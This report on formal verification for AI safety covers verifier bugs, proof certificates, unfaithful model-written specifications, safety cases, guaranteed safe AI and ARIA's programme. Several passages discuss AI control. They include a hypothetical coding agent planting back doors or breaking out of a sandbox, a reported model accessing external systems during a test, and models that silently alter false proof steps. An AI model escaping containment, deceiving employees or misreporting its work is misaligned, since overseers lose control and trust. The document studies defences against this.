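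Three of the four tested verifiers reported proofs of properties that the hidden counterexamples refute. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same two networks because they used the same software library. Both networks contain average pooling, which moves a window across an image and replaces the contents of each window with their average. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width. When the window moved by a different amount, the bounds were wrong, and the library gave no warning.

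One of these networks had nine hidden counterexamples, and each tool claimed a proof for all nine cases in one of its two configurations. A vote between the two tools would have accepted these false proofs. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Zhou and colleagues could not determine why Marabou's 2023 version failed, although its developers suspect its connection to an external solver. On the other 24 networks, α,β-CROWN made no false claims.

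Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built networks for which the correct answer is "robust". In one design, the network begins by computing

*t* + ReLU(α − *x*) + ReLU(*x* − β)

for each input *x*. This equals *t* for every *x* between α and β, so all the permitted inputs lead to the same point. However large the rest of the network is, it gives them all the same label.

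Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 problems, and several reported counterexamples that do not exist. Many of these errors came from numerical tolerances. For example, some verifiers failed when the permitted change was 99.9% of the largest safe one. In a separate test on networks known not to be robust, they found a bug that made a popular verifier give false proofs for certain specifications containing "or". The verifier's developers have fixed the bug. The expected answers are less certain for 22 polynomial networks, because the researchers only searched numerically for a violation and found none.

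### Certificates that a small program can check

If a verifier outputs a certificate with its answer, users can rely on a much simpler program that checks the certificate instead of relying on the verifier. For a refuted property, the counterexample is the certificate. A proof needs a more elaborate certificate, and the earlier network with two ReLUs, *y* = ReLU(*a*) + ReLU(*b*), can illustrate this.

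Suppose the verifier has proved that *y* is always below 2.1. In the case where both ReLUs are on, the network satisfies three equations:

*y* − *a* − *b* = 0, *a* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ = 0, *b* − *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 0.

Adding the equations gives *y* − 2*x*₁ = 0. Since *x*₁ is at most 1, *y* cannot reach 2.1, so no input in this case can violate the claim. The certificate for the case lists the multipliers for the equations, here 1, 1 and 1. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a violation is impossible in a case. The full certificate contains a list for every case, and the checker also confirms that the cases cover all the inputs.

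The checker only has to multiply, add and compare. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that, when the checker uses exact fractions, the time to check one list grows linearly with the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

Producing the certificates requires much greater computing resources. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) ran a certificate-producing version of Marabou on 180 problems about the ACAS Xu networks. The average certificate contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers, and 57 problems ran out of memory at 16 GB. The paper then modified the verifier to discard intermediate results that the final proof did not use. This made the certificates about 80% smaller and cut the average checking time from 66 seconds to 9, but verification took 13% longer.

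After this change, no problem ran out of memory, but 29 of the 180 exceeded the five-hour limit. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN solved every ACAS Xu problem under much shorter time limits. The hardware differed, but the gap in speed is large enough to explain why the fastest verifiers don't routinely produce certificates. On one ACAS Xu problem, a certificate failed the check in some runs, which was the only reason anyone had to doubt the answer. Isac and colleagues suspect numerical instability in Marabou.

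Some techniques that speed up verifiers have no matching rule for certificates, so developers have to switch them off to produce one. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a solution for one such technique, which replaces the network with a smaller over-approximation. The certificate would have one part about the smaller network and another showing that the smaller network's outputs include all those of the original. They have not yet implemented or tested the method.

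The checker can contain errors too. Marabou's original checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) replaced it with one written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that the multipliers it accepts rule out a violation. They proved only some properties of the rest of the code, which includes the part that handles the division into cases. The new checker is also slower on large proofs. A certificate that passes is still a proof about the network computed in exact arithmetic, so the problem with the order of addition remains.

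Desmartin and colleagues consider directly verifying a mature verifier close to infeasible. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine in the VeRAPAk Neural Network Verifier* (2026) verifies a model of one component, which divides the set of inputs into smaller regions. The model is written in Dafny, while the component runs in Python. Fuzz tests compare the two, so the link between the proof and the running code depends on testing.

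### Faults around verified code

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined the research prototypes IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Systems of this kind keep copies of the same data on several servers so that the service can survive the loss of one. All three prototypes came with machine-checked proofs, but the researchers still found 16 bugs.

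| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication between computers | 5 | Verdi crashed if only part of a request arrived at first |
| Reading and writing to disk | 3 | Verdi erased its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Limits on memory and message size | 3 | Verdi ran out of stack memory if one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind |
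| Verification tools | 3 | After an interruption, IronFleet's verifier reported that the files were correct |
| Specifications | 2 | One of Chapar's checks on a client program could never fail |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

The first two rows concern unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated in a way that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could overwrite new data with old. The stack overflow happened in code that a tool had generated from a verified program. The program's proof was correct but did not cover memory use.

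The worst of the tool bugs was in IronFleet's build program, which searched the verifier's output for errors. If the underlying prover crashed, the output still contained a line reporting no errors, and the build program stopped reading there. It then accepted any program, even one that asserted something false. The published package triggered this bug because its 64-bit prover could not start with the 32-bit libraries it included.

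Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching the verified systems for bugs and found no mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree. They counted 12 such mistakes in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Even so, the proofs seem to have prevented the mistakes they were meant to prevent.

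They recommend testing the connecting code by losing, duplicating and reordering messages and making disk operations fail. They also recommend testing the tools on programs that should fail verification, and designing verifiers to report failure whenever anything unexpected happens. Their test suite detects 13 of the 16 bugs, including all of those in the connecting code except the stack overflow. Verifying more of the connecting code would also help. They found no bugs in that part of IronFleet, which had the least unverified code.

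### Specifications that accept the wrong program

IronFleet's servers recognise repeated requests. If a client asks to add 1 to a counter, gets no reply and asks again, the counter should rise only once. Fonseca and colleagues switched this feature off by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not require the feature. IronFleet's developers therefore did not regard the omission as a bug, but a programmer using the system could easily have assumed that the feature was covered by the proof.

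Specifications written by language models have similar faults and can look convincing. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set reaches a maximum. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. The correct one requires a single point *x* where the function is at least as large as at every point *y*. Another requires only that for each *y* there is some *x* where the function is at least as large as at *y*, which is trivial because *x* can be *y* itself. In a software specification, the same mistake would turn "one time limit holds for all inputs" into "every input has some time limit", which means only that the program always stops.

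A model can also correct a mistake without telling the user. Tolmach and Klaus describe an example from *FaithformBench* (2026), in which a system had to formalise the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The system declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became provable, as it would with "assume(false)" in Verus. *FaithformBench* tested eight systems on 12,784 reasoning steps. Among the four fine-tuned for this work, those better at formalising correct steps were also more likely to correct wrong ones silently.

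Requiring the output to compile contributes to this. *LeanSide* (2026) formalises students' proofs, and experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejected the faithful version, so the system kept revising it until the error was gone. If a program has a bug of this kind, the model may remove the bug that the proof was supposed to find.

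In other cases, the formal model describes a different program from the one that runs. Tolmach and Klaus report that when Claude was asked to model how the database Etcd implements the Raft protocol, it returned essentially the specification in the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. On the benchmark that included this task, models' specifications were almost always well-formed, but their conformance to the real code was only about 46%. A similar mismatch can arise when people write code from a verified design. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, which sells testing tools, points out that such code is only as reliable as the programmer's assumptions.

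Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code into the formal model with an ordinary program that follows fixed rules. Correcting one rule then corrects every translation that uses it, and developers can prove the translator correct, as they did for much of the C compiler CompCert. Such a proof is a large project and doesn't cover everything. A study cited by Fonseca and colleagues found 11 bugs in CompCert, out of more than 325 in 11 compilers. Comparing the model and the original program on random inputs, as in the test of Claude's Python interpreter, takes less work, but it can't rule out differences that it doesn't find.

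Someone also has to review the specification. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications for Verus in which language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. A more mechanical test is to break the program on purpose and see whether the proof fails. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this by disabling random pieces of code. It rediscovered the missing requirement in IronFleet after an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on which function it altered. The tool could find the gap only because IronFleet's code handled repeated requests even though its specification didn't require it to.

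## What proofs can contribute to a safety case

A proof establishes one exact statement under stated assumptions. A system's safety depends on many statements being true, some of which are too vague to prove. A safety case uses both provable and vague statements in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

### How a safety case divides a claim

Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to argue that the platform is safe, and the regulator looks for gaps in the argument.

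The argument is a tree. Its author starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and keeps dividing until evidence directly supports each of the smallest claims. The evidence can be a proof, a test result, an inspection or a record of past operation. The author also needs to justify each division, because it may have overlooked a way for the system to fail.

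In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues adapt the method to advanced AI. A developer can argue that a system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system would behave well even without controls, or that a trustworthy AI adviser has judged it safe. Proofs are most useful in arguments about controls, because controls are mostly ordinary software with a clearly defined function.

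### A safety case for a coding agent

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to fix bugs in its online shop. The main claim of the safety case is that the agent can do this for a year without a serious loss of money or customer data. The agent runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit only one folder and contact only two servers. Employees review its changes before they go live.

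| Smaller claim | Best evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No input can corrupt the sandbox's memory | Proof about the compiled code | Whether the processor behaves like the model |
| The agent can't reach files outside its folder | Proof about the access-control code | Whether someone chose the right folder |
| The agent can contact only the two servers | Proof about the network filter | What the agent sends to those servers |
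| Every job stops within 200 steps | Proof about the step counter | Whether each step finishes, which requires a time limit |
| The new code does what the company asked for | Proof if there is a precise specification, otherwise tests and review | Whether the specification matches the request |
| The agent doesn't try to plant a back door | Behavioural tests and monitoring | Behaviour in situations nobody tested |
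| The agent's advice to employees is harmless | Tests and human judgement | Behaviour in situations nobody tested |

The first four claims are about fixed programs, and an engineer can state exactly what each program must never do. Proofs of these claims, like the proof for the capped agent loop, hold whatever the language model outputs, so the company can switch models without repeating them. Proving memory safety used to be too expensive for most software, but Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries suggest that this is changing.

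A proof cannot establish that a program has good intentions, because a specification describes what the program does, not why. Agarwal's definition of alignment, for example, depends only on a system's outputs, so it counts two systems that always give the same outputs as equally aligned, whatever their reasons. The closest claim someone could try to prove is that the agent never plants a back door, whatever its input. This would require an exact definition of a back door. A back door can be as small as a missing permission check, and whether the check should be there depends on who is supposed to have access.

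Harmless advice is hard to specify because the harm depends on the circumstances. "Restart the payment server" may be good advice at night but very costly at noon on the busiest day of the year. Developers therefore rely on training and testing to support claims that advice is harmless. Agarwal classifies reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train models on people's judgements, as a method that gives up soundness.

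If the last two claims are false, the proofs about the sandbox still limit the damage. An agent trying to steal customer data can't read it from another folder. It can still hide a back door in the code it is supposed to edit, or hide data in a message to an approved server, so the employees know to check that code and those messages.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance per year that the agent tries to break out of the sandbox, and a 5% chance that a well-tested sandbox has a flaw it can use. If the two are independent, the yearly risk of a breakout is 0.1%. A proof might reduce the 5% to 0.5%, with the remaining doubt due to its assumptions, which would lower the risk of a breakout to 0.01%. But if there is also a 1% chance that reviewers miss a back door, the total risk falls only from about 1.1% to 1.01%, and the company would gain more from better reviews.

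Dolcetti and colleagues likewise write that a system is only as strong as its weakest component. They criticise researchers for verifying models instead of whole systems, and warn that protocols for connecting AI applications to outside tools create new places to attack.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to support the main claim, not only the claims about software. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this is the only way to keep control of artificial general intelligence. A very capable AI might find a gap in any defence that rests on testing, but it can't do what is mathematically impossible. Because proofs are easy to check, people could use an untrusted AI to search for them. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets the required conditions. They also hope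 that AI can extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the proposal a general form with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

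The arrangement is the same as in verifying a cruise controller, but the environment is much larger, such as a power grid. Because such environments are uncertain, the guarantee is often an upper limit on the probability of harm. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme, lists several kinds of certificate for this purpose, including the supermartingale, a quantity whose expected value never rises.

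For example, suppose an AI orders a drug for a hospital, and the specification allows at most a 2% chance of ever running out. According to the world model, the AI's orders raise the stock by one box each week with a probability *p* of at least 0.6, and otherwise the stock falls by one box. The certificate gives a stock of *n* boxes the value (2/3)ⁿ, which is 1 when the stock is empty. If *p* is 0.6, the expected value after one week is

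0.6 × (2/3)ⁿ⁺¹ + 0.4 × (2/3)ⁿ⁻¹ = (2/3)ⁿ × (0.4 + 0.6) = (2/3)ⁿ.

If *p* is higher, the expected value falls. With ten boxes, the value starts at (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017. The chance of ever running out is at most about 1.7%, because a higher chance would require the expected value to rise.

A simple program can check this certificate. Nobody has to know *p* exactly, and it may change from week to week as long as it stays at 0.6 or above. But if a supplier goes bankrupt and *p* falls to 0.5 for good, the hospital is certain to run out eventually, even though the proof is still valid, because the proof assumes that *p* is at least 0.6.

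### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that proofs are about systems of symbols, not the physical world. Biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules from which a verifier could derive what will happen. Even with such rules, the verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Dickson concludes that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats are very unlikely in the near term.

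Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. It can over-approximate, as the hospital's model does by allowing every *p* from 0.6 upwards. Ammann also proposes checking during operation whether observations still fit the model. The certificate would then cover a combination of the main controller, a monitor and a simpler backup controller that takes over when something unexpected happens.

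A monitor that hands control to a backup works well when it can detect the problem in time and the backup has a safe option. A hospital that automates its ordering, for example, could notice several bad weeks in a row and return to manual ordering before it runs out of supplies. This approach works poorly for an AI that designs new molecules, because the harm might appear years after anyone could have intervened. Developers can instead prove a narrower property, such as that a DNA synthesis machine makes only sequences on an approved list. That proof doesn't require a model of the human body, but the experts who write the list still have to understand which sequences are dangerous.

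Social systems are harder still to model, because people change their behaviour in response to an AI's actions, and may also change it after reading the AI's specification. A range of probabilities wide enough to cover everything they might do may be too wide for a proof to show anything useful.

Dickson also doubted that progress in AI would improve formal models of the world in time. AI has since made proofs about software much easier to produce, but this doesn't show that it will improve those models in time. An AI can find errors in its proofs by running a proof checker, but it can find errors in its model of a river or an economy only by comparing the model with observations.

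### Can anyone specify harm?

The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* distinguishes two reasons for pessimism. The first is that specifications leave out parts of reality. For example, an attacker may learn a secret key by measuring a chip's power use, even if the encryption program is provably correct. The second is that it is difficult to find out what people want and to check that a specification expresses it. The newsletter links this second problem to "Specifications don't exist", a blog post from the verification company Galois, and calls for an organisation that works on the problem full-time.

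Proponents answer partly by comparing the AI's actions with doing nothing. Suppose a power grid has a 2% chance of a blackout today if an AI leaves it alone. A specification could require that the AI's actions never raise that chance above 2.1%. This avoids defining an acceptable grid from scratch, and it doesn't count harm that would have happened anyway.

Someone still has to decide that blackouts are the harm to measure and that an extra 0.1% is acceptable. An AI could meet this specification by always cutting off the same poor district to protect the rest of the grid. Ammann treats such choices as a political problem as well as a technical one. The British programme therefore also includes work on how people who disagree about risks can agree on a specification, and how software can help them find edge cases and hidden assumptions. Ammann expects this work to become more important as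 AI finds more of the proofs, since trust will then depend mostly on the specifications.

### Can the tools handle large networks?

Dolcetti and colleagues point out that the networks in verification competitions have at most a few million parameters, while large language models can have hundreds of billions. Even VGGNet16, from the 2026 competition, has less than a thousandth as many parameters as a language model of that size.

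The usual specifications don't suit generated text, so a faster verifier would not be enough. Dolcetti and colleagues suggest reinterpreting robustness to mean that similar prompts lead to similar answers. But "this mushroom is safe to eat" and "this mushroom is not safe to eat" are similar by most measures, despite their opposite meanings. They also mention proving that a text is not plagiarised, which would require an exact definition of plagiarism.

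Proponents can avoid verifying the large network by having it propose a plan or a small controller, which the verifier then checks. CaMeLoT checks an agent's plans this way, and shields apply the same idea to single actions. Ammann wants the AI to supply the certificates as well.

The approach works only if a verifier can check the AI's output against a world model, which is possible for a hospital's ordering policy but not for a conversation about a medical diagnosis. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page acknowledges this difference, describing the programme's original aim as demonstrating a safer alternative to the general-purpose chat interface through which many people use AI.

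### What ARIA's programme has changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, is funding the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. Work began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and will finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI act in areas such as energy or clinical trials only with quantitative safety guarantees. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would help create a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

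ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. It had intended to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning, but it cancelled the award shortly before applications closed and moved the money to tools for writing and checking formal models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon gain the required abilities anyway.

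ARIA later also cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications, but let existing projects finish. The programme had relied on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA writes that this turned out to be wrong. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser. In a May 2026 plan, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

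The results so far are mostly foundations. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 funded projects on the theory of world models, specifications and certificates. Together, they are meant to produce a definition of formal languages for describing all three, about as long as a dissertation. ARIA's *Funded projects* marks at least seven of them as closed by September 2026. In a project on drug supply chains, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their work. Galois is developing Metron, a benchmark for how well AI can reason formally about code.

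None of these is an AI system that runs a hospital's supplies or a power grid under a proved limit on harm. ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the lack of political agreement, so the change is not evidence that the original method fails. But ARIA is now less likely to find out whether that method works, because it cancelled the funding round that would have tested the method on a larger scale.

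### Proving the software around the model

The new direction is to prove properties of the ordinary software around the neural network, not the network itself. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, argues that this is a more tractable problem. An attack over a computer network consists of bits, and it succeeds by driving a program into a state its designers did not intend. Engineers can specify the permitted states and prove that the program never leaves them, without modeling biology or society.

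ARIA's list of targets includes sandboxes, the barriers between programs that share a computer, and the software that runs AI models for customers. A proof about the software that runs the models might show that one customer can never read another's prompts, or that nobody can copy the model's weights through the service. ARIA also wants proofs about proof checkers, because an AI that searches hard enough for a proof may find a bug in the checker instead.

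There is some evidence that verified software resists attack. In HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, vehicles that used verified components, including a helicopter that can carry a crew, withstood sustained attempts to break into them. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that formal verification is becoming urgent, since AI helps attackers find flaws and they need only one. Galois has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells formal verification, but the argument can be judged on its merits.

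AI developers already need better containment. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions. A proof might have helped if the cause was a flaw in the sandbox's code, but not if someone had given the model too much access.

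ARIA's call excludes several kinds of attack because formal verification doesn't stop people from being deceived, configuring a system badly or installing a compromised component, and it usually ignores physical leaks such as power use. ARIA estimates that attacks without phishing, social engineering or compromised suppliers account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect software would leave more than half of that cost. For AI, deception may be the most important exclusion, because a model that can't break out of a sandbox may still persuade an employee to copy something out of it.

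ARIA therefore plans to have every proved system attacked. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and the builders spend the last week studying the results and choosing the next target. The attackers can see all the work, including the assumptions. By December 2026, ARIA had committed £22 million to eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

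Alcides Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes a project by the company SF-Tensor to formalise PTX, a low-level language for NVIDIA's graphics processors, so that developers can prove that the programs doing an AI model's arithmetic are correct. Such a proof would help with the rounding problems that make network verifiers unsound in practice. It wouldn't make the model's advice any safer, because a network can give harmful advice even when its arithmetic is correct.

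*Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* dropped its earlier name, which referred to guaranteed safe AI, partly because "guarantee" doesn't suggest several imperfect layers of defence. In the coding agent's safety case, a proved sandbox is also more accurately described as one strong layer of defence than as a guarantee, and the company still needs the other layers.

### What aviation regulators accept

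Aviation already has rules for using proofs as evidence. American and European regulators accept DO-178C, an industry standard for aircraft software, as a way to show that software is fit to fly. Its supplement DO-333, published in 2011, sets out how a manufacturer can use formal methods in place of some reviews and tests. Before then, Airbus had replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs on the A380.

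Under DO-333, the manufacturer must use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, show that the method is sound, and justify every assumption. If the proof is about source code, the manufacturer must also show that the property still holds after compilation. Some tests on the aircraft's actual computer are still required.

Trained networks fit badly into this system. DO-178C expects engineers to trace each part of a program back to a requirement, but they cannot trace a weight of −0.31 in Urban's small network to any requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed separate guidance. Its concept paper of March 2024 covers machine learning that assists people or works with them, but not more autonomous systems. It calls for "learning assurance", meaning evidence that the data and training were adequate and that the network handles new and disturbed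 inputs.

EASA treats formal methods as one possible source of that evidence. In a 2023 study, *ForMuLA*, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined how to use them on a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. Properties suited to these methods include stability under small changes in the sensor readings. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more detailed rules for trustworthy AI. Dolcetti and colleagues want regulators in other industries to demand guarantees for machine learning too, by analogy with older safety-critical software.

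A regulator who receives a proof must also be able to confirm that it is about the product on sale. Ammann lists this as an unsolved problem, especially when the manufacturer wants to keep its code secret. The simplest solution is to publish everything. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind has released the files behind its proofs about Signal, so outsiders can check them. An AI company is unlikely to publish the weights of its best model.

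### Safety cases at AI companies

OpenAI adopted safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), but no leading AI company appears to have published one whose main claim rests on a formal proof. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) explored arguments based on studying a model's internals, on outside controls, and on whether training gave the model a reason to develop dangerous goals. All three depend mainly on experiments and judgement.

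Some of the smaller claims in a safety case would be good candidates for proof. For example, OpenAI states that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Tests can show that this usually works, but to prove it, engineers would have to show that the order always arrives in time, which is difficult if the network between the computers can fail.

A different design would make the proof easier. Each computer could stop its job automatically unless it had received a new permit within the last 30 seconds, and the central system could halt a job by withholding permits. A lost message would then stop the job instead of letting it continue. The proof would need to cover only the program that checks the permits, its clock and its ability to stop the job, whatever the AI model does.
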